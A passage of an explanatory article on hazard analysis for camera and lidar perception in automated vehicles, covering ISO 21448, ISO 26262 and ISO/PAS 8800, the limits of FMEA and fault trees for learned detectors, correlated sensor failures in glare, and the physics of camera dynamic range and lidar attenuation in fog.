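# Hazard analysis for learned perception: finding sensing failures in camera and lidar systems before deployment

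## How a camera and lidar pipeline can be unsafe when nothing is broken

Hazard analysis is the work safety engineers do, before anyone uses a product, to find ways it could hurt people. Engineers developed many of its methods for machines that become dangerous when a part fails, such as when a valve sticks, a wire breaks or a program crashes. Automated vehicles find other road users with cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), and use trained models to interpret the data. Such a vehicle can hit someone even when every part works as built, because the sensor or the model can't handle the light, the weather, the distance or an object's appearance.

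The problem affects both driverless taxis and ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking or lane keeping, which depend on the same kinds of sensor and model. Driverless taxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

The example used throughout is a car driving west along a town street at 50 km/h, shortly before sunset. The sun is a few degrees above the road, almost straight ahead. Forty metres in front of the car, a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb.

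### From light to object list

The perception pipeline runs from the sensor through signal processing and a trained model to a list of objects. The driving software plans its braking and steering from that list and has no other information about the street. Each stage has to pass on less data than it receives, and the danger is that it drops something the driving software needs. An eight-megapixel camera that takes 30 frames a second at 12 bits per pixel produces almost three gigabits every second, while the finished list for one frame may fill a few kilobytes.

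The camera's lens focuses light onto a grid of pixels, and each pixel collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it during the exposure. Once a pixel holds all the charge it can, it outputs the same maximum value however much more light arrives, so detail above that level is lost. When the sun is in view, the exposure control shortens the exposure to keep most of the picture below this limit, which leaves the dark coat only a few grey levels above black. Light scattered in the windscreen and lens also adds a pale haze to the same part of the image.

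An image processor next fills in missing colour values, smooths out noise and compresses the brightness range into fewer levels, often 256 per colour. It may also shrink the picture. Each step discards small differences between neighbouring pixels. These differences usually do not matter, but in the low sun they may be all that separates the coat from the shadowed house front behind it.

A lidar sends out a short infrared pulse and times the echo. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo from the pedestrian at 40 metres arrives after about 267 nanoseconds. Because sunlight also reaches the detector, the receiver records only echoes above a threshold; a lower threshold would add many false points. The lidar outputs a cloud of points, each with a position and usually an echo strength. The cloud leaves out weak echoes and anything that lies between the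 beams. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring points are 14 centimetres apart at 40 metres, and a person half a metre wide receives three or four points in each row. At 100 metres, the same person receives one or two.

The model is usually a neural network trained on many labelled examples. It turns the image or point cloud into candidate boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a score between 0 and 1. A filter then removes duplicates and every box that scores below a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a pedestrian scores 0.45, the filter removes the pedestrian's box, and later stages have no record of it. Lowering the threshold would keep this pedestrian, but it would also let through more false detections, such as shadows and signposts.

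Finally, fusion software combines the camera and lidar results, and a tracker links detections from one frame to the next to estimate speed. Many trackers report an object only after detecting it in several frames, which suppresses flicker but delays the report. The order of these steps varies between designs. Some feed both sensors' data into a single network, and some recent driving systems train one network to go from images to a planned path without an explicit object list. Such a network still loses information, but in places that are harder to inspect.

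### From low sun to harm

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard that engineers call ISO 21448, provides the vocabulary for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by functional insufficiencies.

A functional insufficiency is a limit in the specification or performance of a system that works as built. For example, a specification may omit a road sign, or a sensor may have limited range (ISO, 2022). The car in the low sun may well have both kinds of insufficiency. Its camera cannot capture detail in both the sky around the sun and a dark coat in one exposure, and its developers may never have specified the sun angles at which the detector must still find a person.

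The insufficiency does harm only with a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In this example, the triggering condition is the sun close to the line of sight. The standard also allows for several conditions that build up gradually. The example fits this well, because the system might still detect a pedestrian in a white shirt with the sun in the same position, or one in a dark coat at noon.

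Together they produce a missed object, a real object that the detector does not report. ISO 21448 classes this as an output insufficiency, a shortcoming in what one element passes to the next. Whether the miss affects the car's behaviour depends on the design. If the lidar finds the pedestrian and the fusion software accepts a detection from one sensor alone, the car brakes and the camera's miss has no consequence. The standard therefore separates insufficiencies that lead directly to hazardous behaviour from those that do so only in combination with an insufficiency in another element. An analyst has to be careful about assigning the camera's weakness to the second class, because the same sun also raises the background light at the lidar's receiver.

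If both sensors miss the pedestrian, the hazardous behaviour is that the car holds its speed. Even a temporary miss can be dangerous because it delays braking. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop. It therefore stops in time if the pedestrian enters the object list at 40 metres. If the pedestrian enters the list at 20 metres, the car reaches them at about 22 km/h, and at 12 metres, it reaches them at about 41 km/h. A test that checks only whether the detector found the pedestrian at some point would pass all three cases.

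Harm then occurs only if someone is in the car's path and no one gains control in time. Whether a person can intervene depends on the level of automation. In a Level 2 system, the driver must supervise constantly and may still brake. A driver who has fallen asleep did not cause the system to miss the object but has removed the last safeguard, which the standard calls indirect misuse. A Level 4 system drives itself within set limits without a human fallback, so it does not have this safeguard.

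Perception can also produce a false detection, which is a reported object that is not there or is badly misplaced. In ISO's example of a triggering condition, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. A developer who accepts lower-scoring detections to avoid missing the pedestrian may cause more braking of this kind, with traffic following close behind.

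ISO calls a triggering condition "potential" until someone has established that it can set off a hazardous reaction, and it treats insufficiencies the same way. The distinction matters before deployment because almost everything an analyst writes down at a desk is potential in this sense. Tests are needed to establish which items on the list can lead to a hazardous reaction.

### The conditions a system is meant for, and the data it learned from

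The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the manufacturer specified a driving function. It can include limits on the time of day and the state of the vehicle. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified", so the written specification determines the domain. If it says "dry urban roads in daylight", low sun is inside the domain even if no one ever tested the car in it. A manufacturer can exclude low sun, but the car must then detect that it is leaving its domain and either hand over to a driver or stop safely.

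A trained model is also limited, unintentionally, by the data it learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality for Automated Driving Systems* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), which covers 51 papers, lists biased and incomplete training data among the inherent limits of such models. It distinguishes a lack of generalisation, where a model reacts unpredictably to new events, from a lack of robustness, where it reacts inconsistently to nearly identical inputs.

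Some arithmetic shows how a shift can hide behind a good test result. A detector's overall miss rate is the average of its miss rates in each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

overall miss rate = Σ (share of condition × miss rate in that condition)

Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in ordinary light and 40% in low sun, and low sun makes up 0.5% of the test set. The overall miss rate is then 2.2%, barely worse than in ordinary light. On a westbound commute where a fifth of the encounters happen in low sun, the rate rises to 9.6%, although the detector has not changed. These figures are invented, but a change in weather, season or city can raise a detector's miss rate in the same way.

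### Faults, and the methods built to find them

A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, such as a dead pixel, a broken cable or a software bug. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The functional safety standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, which was first published in 2011. A second edition followed in 2018.

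Work under ISO 26262 starts with a list of hazardous events, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian at town speed". The team rates each event on how severe the injuries would likely be (severity, S0 to S3), how common the driving situation is (exposure, E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for a driver to avert the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D. The highest rating on all three scales gives D, and each step down on any scale generally lowers the level by one. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. Every hazardous event then gets a safety goal, which engineers break down into hardware and software requirements.

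Two older methods help them find the faults that could violate such a goal. In the first, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists how each component can fail (the camera delivers no image, a frozen image, or an image with dead rows) and traces each failure's effect on the pipeline and then on the car. Many teams also score each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, and deal with the worst first.

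In fault tree analysis (FTA), the analyst starts from an unwanted event, asks what could cause it, joins the causes with AND and OR gates, and repeats the question for each cause. If the car fails to brake only when camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian, and each independently misses one pedestrian in a hundred, the tree gives a one in ten thousand probability of failing to brake. If low sun makes both miss together in one encounter in a thousand, the true probability is more than ten times higher. An analyst can include "sun in the camera" in either method, but analysts usually start from component failures, and so miss hazards that matter for learned perception.

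### How three standards divide the ground

ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that a function is safe if it works as intended, and it covers cases where the function doesn't. ISO 21448 covers whether that assumption is true. It applies to systems ranging from emergency braking and simple driver assistance to full automation, wherever safety depends on complex sensors and algorithms to perceive the surroundings. It identifies functions that use machine learning as a particular concern.

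ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be read as a systematic fault, meaning a design mistake, but separates the two because they call for different measures. This is a fair reason. A second identical camera protects the car if the first one fails, but it does almost nothing against sun glare. A different sensor, a changed specification, more suitable training data or a narrower operational design domain would help with glare.

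ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers output insufficiencies as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors when they arise in an AI element, such as a trained model. It focuses on machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks, and describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document with a simpler publication process than a full international standard.

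ISO 21448 contains a table that assigns causes of hazardous events to standards. The following assignments apply that table to the car in the low sun and add ISO/PAS 8800, a later document, according to its scope.

| What goes wrong | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| A row of dead pixels or a software bug hides the pedestrian | ISO 26262 |
| The camera cannot hold bright sky and a dark coat in one exposure | ISO 21448 |
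| The trained model gives the pedestrian too low a score | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The driver of a car that needs supervision has fallen asleep | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| An attacker has exploited a security weakness | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| The lidar beam injures somebody's eye | Product standards such as IEC 60825 |

A single crash can have causes that fall under different standards. A slightly dirty lens, an ageing sensor and a low sun can together make the system miss a pedestrian, and a team that works through each standard separately may never document that combination.

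### Known and unknown, safe and hazardous

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel and colleagues list the four resulting groups with their numbers.

- Area 1, known and not hazardous: the pedestrian crosses at noon, and tests have shown that the car brakes.
- Area 2, known and hazardous: the pedestrian crosses in low sun, and tests have shown that the car may not brake.
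- Area 3, unknown and hazardous: perhaps the low sun reflects off a wet road in a way nobody has considered, and the car would not brake.
- Area 4, unknown and not hazardous: some other odd combination that nobody has considered, which the car would handle well.

The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3. The standard's clauses follow the order of the work. The developers first specify the function and its design, including the limits they already know. They then identify hazards for the whole vehicle, evaluate the risk and set an acceptance criterion, for example no more than one accident in a certain number of kilometres, which they may derive from traffic statistics. Next, they search for potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions in the sensors, planning algorithms and actuators, and in foreseeable misuse. Most hazard analysis methods contribute to this step. The developers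 then judge whether the system's response to each condition they find is acceptable.

Where it is not, they modify the function by improving the system (a camera with a wider brightness range), restricting it (lower speed when the sun is ahead) or handing authority to the driver. This changes the specification, so they have to restart the analysis from the new one. Repeating the analysis matters more for trained models than for most machinery, because retraining a detector on low-sun images can also change how it performs at noon. A scenario may then move back from Area 1 to Area 2 even though the retraining was not aimed at it.

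For known scenarios, developers verify sensing, planning and actuation separately, then test the integrated system and estimate the risk that remains. They cannot write test cases for unknown scenarios, so they expose the system to conditions they did not choose, for instance in long drives on public roads, and compare the result with a validation target, such as a stated number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Each hazardous scenario they discover moves from Area 3 (unknown) to Area 2 (known), where developers can work on it. Area 2 may therefore grow for a while in a project that is going well. A final evaluation precedes the decision on release, and monitoring continues once customers use the function.

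Of the two hazardous areas, Area 2 is a list that a developer can check entry by entry, but the developer can only infer the size of Area 3 from how rarely new surprises turn up and how thorough the search was.

### Where the rules stand at the end of 2026

All three standards are under revision or due for it. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of a new edition of ISO 26262's part on supporting processes opened on 14 October 2026. The draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, still covers malfunctioning behaviour but not nominal performance. Work on a second edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, and the 2022 edition remains in use until that work is finished. ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024, and ISO has listed it as due for revision since 10 February 2026.

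The United Nations has meanwhile moved towards binding rules. In June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum voted on matching texts under two treaties. One is a regulation under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China and has no mutual recognition. A legal step remains for the 1958 agreement, although press reports described the rules as adopted. According to the notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the draft, provisionally numbered 185, counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. It cannot enter into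 force before the end of January 2027.

The regulation's requirements for hazard analysis focus more on process and argument than on test scores. A manufacturer must have processes for identifying, managing and mitigating risks, according to the law firm summary Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, and must present the results in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and real-world driving, and monitoring must continue after approval. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The accompanying guidance, UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation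 Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), covers performance in nominal and critical situations as well as in failures, so an analysis limited to broken parts would fall short of it. The safety case therefore depends heavily on the manufacturer's own list of hazards. If that list omits low sun, the safety case will contain no argument about it, and the omission will be discovered only if an assessor asks about low sun or a vehicle encounters it on the road.

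## The theoretical argument: what fault-based methods leave out

The case against relying on FMEA and FTA for learned perception starts with the inputs they require. Both methods require a list of components and a specification that defines when a component has failed. Any calculation also requires failure rates that can meaningfully be multiplied and added.

Germany's car industry association, VDA (2025), describes these inputs in a guide to risk analysis for software. For an FMEA, a team needs descriptions of the software's functions, architecture, interfaces, data flows and operating states. For a fault tree, it needs the functional architecture and an unwanted event, usually the violation of a stated goal. According to the guide, an FMEA covers only what the team knows at the time and leaves out risks from states that nobody has specified or modelled.

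The component list is the least troublesome input to a fault-based analysis. An analyst can go through a camera pipeline one component at a time, but the list will omit low sun because it is not a component.

### A specification for "pedestrian"

Under ISO 26262, engineers refine safety requirements step by step and check each refinement against its specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that this works only if the requirements are complete. Nobody has written complete requirements for recognising a pedestrian. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) illustrates the difficulty with a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot". Read literally, this excludes people in wheelchairs and people lying in the road. Changing "pedestrian" to "person" would include them, but it would also include the drivers of oncoming cars.

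Developers give the model labelled examples instead. The white paper treats this dataset as part of the specification, so a gap in the data is a gap in the specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* is more critical of training data. It argues that a specification can cover an unlimited number of inputs, whereas a training set is always incomplete and may not even represent the inputs it leaves out. An earlier paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), proposes a compromise in which developers write detailed requirements for the data and verify the dataset against them. This would help with low sun, as long as the people writing the requirements think to include it.

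The specification argument is weaker than it looks, though. A fault tree needs an event that people can recognise when it happens, and "a person stood 40 metres ahead and was not in the object list" is such an event. Two people watching the recording would nearly always agree on whether it happened. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that supported the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. One requirement it gives as an example is that the system must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre along the road. This requirement is clear, but thorough testing will always find cases that violate it, and under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve every error they identify.

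Engineers can read the code of a braking controller and work out which inputs will make it go wrong. A network that turns millions of pixel values into a score of 0.45 has no written rule to inspect, so they cannot find the causes of its failures this way.

The higher-level description of what the vehicle should do can also be incomplete. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If the description does not require the car to adapt its speed to a bad road surface, an ISO 26262 analysis finds no malfunction when the car drives into a pothole at full speed, and so produces no safety requirement.

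### Errors that return with the input

Failure rates are a harder problem. Engineers have measured how long many hardware parts last on average, and they can use these figures in a fault tree. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that software failures are instead systematic: they have a definite cause in the design, such as two parts of a program wrongly accessing the same variable, and only a design change removes them. Khlaaf concludes that treating these failures as random is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems behind them. VDA likewise advises that the probability calculations in FTA usually do not apply to software, because reliable statistics are lacking, and recommends the method mainly for tracing causes.

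A trained detector's errors are systematic in this sense. A detector with fixed weights returns the same boxes when given the same image twice, apart from small rounding differences, so Khlaaf's description of machine learning models as non-deterministic is loose when applied to it. Its misses look random because no two images from the road are identical, but similar images tend to produce similar errors. Replacing a broken camera cable fixes the one car it affects, but if the detector gives a dark coat in low sun too low a score, every car with that software has the same weakness on every clear evening, and replacing the unit does not fix it.

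Probabilities are still meaningful here. Werling and colleagues treat a missed pedestrian as a random event and estimate its probability from a representative sample of encounters. This is legitimate because the encounters vary at random even if the detector does not. But the estimate holds only for the mix of conditions in the sample, and multiplying two such estimates is especially misleading.

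### Two cameras in the same sun

Suppose a manufacturer fits two identical forward cameras, each with its own copy of the detector, and the car brakes if either one reports a pedestrian. Glare is present 0.2% of the time. In glare, each camera misses the pedestrian with probability 0.5, and otherwise with probability 0.00001. (The figures are invented.) The overall miss probability of one camera is

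0.002 × 0.5 + 0.998 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00101

or about one in 990. An analyst who has only this average, and who assumes that the cameras fail independently, joins them with an AND gate and squares it:

0.00101 × 0.00101 ≈ 0.00000102

This is about one in a million. The correct calculation multiplies within each condition and only then adds up. The vertical bar means "given":

P(both miss) = Σ P(condition) × P(first misses | condition) × P(second misses | condition)

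= 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.998 × 0.00001 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0005

The cameras therefore both miss about one pedestrian in 2,000, some 490 times as many as the first calculation suggested.

The correct calculation still treats the two cameras' errors as independent within glare. They are correlated overall because glare reaches both cameras at once. If one camera has missed a pedestrian, there is a 99% chance that glare is present, so the chance that the other camera has missed too is about 50% rather than 0.1%.

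Outside glare, the second camera cuts the chance of a miss from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion, which helps with faults such as a loose connector. But 99% of a single camera's misses happen in glare, and the second camera only halves those. Even that overstates the benefit, because identical cameras a few centimetres apart receive nearly the same image, and identical detectors tend to fail on the same frames. If they always fail together, the chance that both miss is one in 990, the same as with one camera.

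A different sensor helps to the extent that it misses pedestrians at other times. The table pairs the same camera with several partners.

| Partner | Partner's miss probability in glare | Partner's miss probability otherwise | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 in 990 |
| Identical camera, errors independent within glare | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Different sensor, weakened by glare | 0.05 | 0.00101 | 1 in 20,000 |
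| Different sensor, unaffected by glare | 0.00101 | 0.00101 | 1 in 980,000 |

On average, the sensor in the last row misses about one pedestrian in 990, the same as the second camera. But the pair that includes it fails almost 500 times less often than the two cameras do.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that the assumption of independent sensor failures holds reasonably well when direct sun blinds a camera but a radar keeps measuring distances. The assumption can break down when a software fault freezes or delays the data before fusion, or when a calibration error shifts positions while every sensor still appears healthy.

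Sensors that work on different physical principles can also share weaknesses. According to Werling and colleagues, radar and lidar software both sometimes struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, so both may miss the same stopped car. A shared cause can also affect more than the sensors. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop. Werling and colleagues think that using different sensor principles often reduces such dependence but doesn't remove it.

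The assumption of independence is tempting because it saves so much testing. In another example from the BMW framework, a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. A cautious estimate adds one to each number of misses and two to the number of encounters, so that a sensor with no recorded misses is not assigned a miss probability of zero. This gives miss probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. To support the same figure by testing the whole system, the developers would need about 100,000 encounters without a braking failure, a hundred times as many.

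Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, worked out how quickly correlation destroys this saving. If two subsystems each fail with the same small probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ (0 for unrelated, 1 for always together), then

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

In the glare example, ρ is about 0.49, and the first term accounts for nearly all of the result. Under the most favourable assumptions considered, two independent subsystems would cut the necessary test data by a factor of more than 28,000. A correlation of 0.01 would reduce that factor to about 100.

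They also measured error correlations between small networks that classified handwritten letters or small colour photographs. Pairs with the same training data had correlations of 0.71 on letters and about 0.74 on photographs, and different architectures or starting weights hardly changed this. Separate training data lowered the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Each letter network was then wrong about 10% of the time, which implies that when one erred, the other also erred in roughly six cases out of ten. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* had suggested running pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets side by side, so that disagreement would reveal a failure. If road detectors behave like these small networks, many failures would produce no disagreement. They may not, because the tasks were far simpler than finding people in traffic. In a further test with three-dimensional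 digits, using views from different directions to stand in for different sensors lowered the correlation more, but it was still too high to give the full saving.

### Why a high integrity rating does not remove the hazard

Giving the camera a high automotive safety integrity level would not solve the problem of glare, because the level determines how rigorously engineers must guard against faults. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, the car must avoid a vehicle that partly blocks its lane, and the requirement receives level B. To find bugs, engineers must then take measures that include analysing the source code automatically and running tests that exercise every line and branch of the program. A separate risk calculation gives the acceptable limit for failures to react, which is one in two million such encounters. This figure does not map directly onto an integrity level, and later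 validation must determine whether the sensors achieve it. Level D would require stricter measures against faults, but a dark coat in low sun would still be only a few grey levels above black in the camera image.

The clearest published case involves a low level of driving automation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, 2026) considers a Level 2 car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car may then leave its lane and hit something.

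In a hypothetical case, Abbaspour and colleagues' ISO 26262 analysis rates severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2, which together fall below integrity level A. Their ISO 21448 analysis gives the same severity and controllability, and because neither is zero, the team must assess the remaining risk. A cause tree then shows how a learning problem in the model could lead to the collision. Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without showing it, that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. Their reasoning would still apply if the integrity level were higher, because integrity levels concern malfunctions and the software in this case has not malfunctioned.

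### What a fault tree can hold

An analyst can still include glare in a fault tree. For the two cameras, an OR gate would join the branches "glare, and both cameras miss" and "no glare, and both cameras miss", and the tree would give the correct figure of one in 2,000. VDA explicitly allows external influences as basic events, and one of its example top events is an assistance system failing to detect an obstacle. Its guide also covers common cause analysis, in which a team looks for anything that could disable several functions at once. The environmental influences it lists for this analysis are temperature, vibration and electromagnetic disturbance, but a team could add light.

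Several researchers have adapted the older methods to trained models. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) applies an analysis similar to FMEA to the error classes of a pedestrian detector, tracing missed pedestrians to insufficiencies in the model and their causes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) contains a fault tree for an emergency braking system in which one basic event is insufficient performance of the learned component, without any hardware failure. The tree assigns that event a probability budget, which sets how well the detector has to perform, but the detector's actual performance must be measured separately.

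*Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, by Zeller at Siemens, added "deficiencies" to fault trees. A deficiency combines an insufficiency, such as a camera's limited brightness range, with the condition that triggers it, such as low sun. Zeller tried this on a small rover with ultrasonic sensors and a camera-based pedestrian detector, and found that the trees showed where protective measures were missing. But there was not yet a way to assign probabilities to the deficiencies.

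Another difficulty is that the harm from a perception error depends on how long it lasts. Missing a pedestrian in one frame usually does no harm, because the car can brake slightly harder afterwards, but a long run of misses can cause a crash. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) therefore built fault trees whose events are patterns of error over time, such as the total time the detector loses the obstacle during an approach. Ordinary fault trees allow only "failed" or "not failed". Werling and colleagues found this too coarse for detailed work, since a late detection may still let the car lose most of its speed before a collision. They use fault trees early in development and then move to Bayesian networks, which can represent distances and shared causes directly.

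They also object to keeping two separate safety concepts, one for faults and one for insufficiencies, in a Level 3 car, because the same redundant sensors protect against both, and two sets of documents create extra work and can leave gaps. They accept the division at lower levels of automation because the driver can take over. For instance, a simple limit on steering force can stop a lane-keeping system from steering violently, and the driver can probably correct a gentle movement.

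### The pedestrian between parked cars

A broader objection is that much of the analysis has nothing to do with machine learning. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues this using a hypothetical example in which an automated vehicle drives along a straight city street past a row of parked vehicles. A pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step out.

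Nolte and colleagues begin with the vehicle's behaviour. The hazard is injury to a vulnerable road user. The hazardous behaviour is that the vehicle stays in its lane at a speed too high to brake in time, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with such road users. An analyst can specify all of this without knowing whether the software was learned or hand-written, or even whether the cause will be an insufficiency or a broken part.

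They then apply ISO 21448. The vehicle cannot correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do, because its specification does not mention hidden areas that may contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. The remedies are to include hidden areas in the model of the vehicle's surroundings and to require the vehicle to respond to people who may emerge from them. This step also does not depend on the software's implementation.

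Machine learning comes into the argument only at the end. If trained models perform perception and decision-making, the omission in the specification also leaves a gap in the definition of their inputs. One possible remedy is to require that the training set contain labelled hidden areas. Nolte and colleagues conclude that AI components bring specific risks of insufficient performance, but that many difficulties usually blamed on AI come from driving in an open world that no developer can fully foresee.

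The example suits their argument rather well. A camera cannot see through a parked van whatever software processes its images, so the learned part has little to do with the cause. In the low-sun case, the behaviour-level analysis would still describe a car holding its speed towards a pedestrian, without reference to AI, but the AI-specific part would be much larger. Requiring labelled low-sun images would not show that the retrained detector finds people in them, and engineers could not find this out by inspecting the model. They would have to measure its miss rate at different sun angles and distances, and with different clothing.

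### How much of the "different methods" claim survives

Fault-based methods can represent these hazards, and at vehicle level there is little reason to have a special method for learned software. But FMEA and FTA offer little help in finding the information the analysis needs. To draw the correct tree for the two cameras, somebody had to know that glare matters, how often it occurs and how often each camera fails in it. An analyst working down from "the car does not brake" may stop at "the camera misses the pedestrian" and enter the average miss rate, and the tree would look complete even though it left out glare.

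Engineers therefore have to search for the relevant conditions before they build the tree, and take its numbers from measurements. Hand-written perception software requires this search too, as Nolte and colleagues' argument implies. Learning makes the search harder because some of the conditions have no obvious physical explanation. An engineer who understands lenses can predict trouble with low sun, but has no comparable way to predict that a detector will miss people carrying large umbrellas because its training data contained few of them.

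Only a comparison of the methods on the same system can show whether guide words or models of the control system lead analysts to more such conditions than a carefully run FMEA.

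## Physical tests: sensors in fog chambers and cars on test tracks

Engineers can predict many sensing problems from optics, because every camera and lidar has physical limits that more training data cannot remove. Laboratory, outdoor and track tests measure these limits for a particular sensor or car. Occasionally the tests also reveal a problem that engineers would not have predicted from optics.

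### Cameras in glare, darkness and rain

A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest detail it can record in one exposure. For a single pixel, this is the largest charge the pixel can hold divided by the random electrical noise it produces in the dark. Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels:

dynamic range in dB = 20 × log₁₀(largest charge / noise)

A pixel that can hold 10,000 electrons and has 2.5 electrons of noise covers a brightness range of 4,000 to 1, or 72 dB. The disc of a low sun can be more than a million times as bright as a dark coat in shadow, which is over 120 dB. Many automotive cameras therefore combine a short and a long exposure into one picture. This recovers detail in both the bright and dark areas, but if one exposure follows the other, anything that moves between them may appear smeared or doubled.

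A wider dynamic range does not help much with haze that forms in the optics. Suppose a pixel aimed at the coat collects 20 electrons and a pixel aimed at the wall behind it collects 40. Light arrives at random, so a count of N electrons varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. The coat's count therefore varies by four or five electrons and the wall's by about six, so the difference of 20 stands out. If sunlight scattering in a dusty windscreen adds 400 electrons to both, the counts become 420 and 440, and each varies by about 21. The difference of 20 is then no larger than the noise, and subtracting the average haze in software does not remove that noise.

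The same square-root rule limits cameras at night. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons in daylight varies by 1%, and one that collects 100 under dipped headlights varies by 10%. A longer exposure collects more light but adds motion blur. In an image from a camera with 35 pixels per degree of view, a pedestrian half a metre wide at 40 metres is 25 pixels wide. During a 30-millisecond exposure, which is close to the longest possible at 30 frames a second, walking across the road at 5 km/h blurs the pedestrian by only two pixels. But if the car is turning at 20 degrees a second, the whole scene shifts by 21 pixels, nearly the width of the pedestrian. A turn at a dark junction is therefore a harder case than a straight road with the same lighting.

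A water drop on the lens or windscreen is too close to the camera to be in focus. It acts as an extra lens, bending light from one part of the scene onto pixels that should show another, so it distorts a patch of the picture without blacking it out. Dirt blocks some of the light and scatters the rest, which lowers the contrast in the patch. The review *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* lists water-repellent coatings and heated lenses among the remedies. Wipers help only if the camera is behind the part of the windscreen they sweep.

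### The lidar range equation

A lidar supplies its own light, so it works at midnight as well as at noon. But its light has to travel to the target and back. For a matt surface wider than the laser beam, the power that returns is

P(R) = P₀ × (ρ cos θ / π) × (A / R²) × η × exp(−2αR)

where

- P(R) is the power the receiver collects from a target at distance R, in watts
- P₀ is the power of the outgoing pulse, in watts
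- ρ is the target's reflectivity, the share of the light it reflects, from 0 to 1
- θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface
- A is the area of the receiving lens, in square metres
- R is the distance to the target, in metres
- η is the share of the light that gets through the sensor's own optics
- α is the attenuation coefficient of the air, per metre.

In clear air, α is almost zero and the signal falls with the square of the distance. Fog adds the exponential term, because each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light. The exponent has a factor of 2 because the pulse crosses the fog twice.

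*FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of synthetic driving scenes, defines visibility as the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. This makes visibility equal to ln(20)/α, or roughly 3/α, so fog with 50 metres of visibility has an α of about 0.06 per metre. For a target at 50 metres, the fog term is

exp(−2 × 0.06 × 50) = exp(−6) ≈ 0.0025

In fog with 50 metres of visibility, a target 50 metres away returns about 0.25% of the lidar signal it would return in clear air. The share is the same in any fog for a target at the limit of visibility, because 5% of the light survives each way and 5% of 5% is 0.25%. If visibility improves to 100 metres, the target at 50 metres returns 5% of its clear-air signal.

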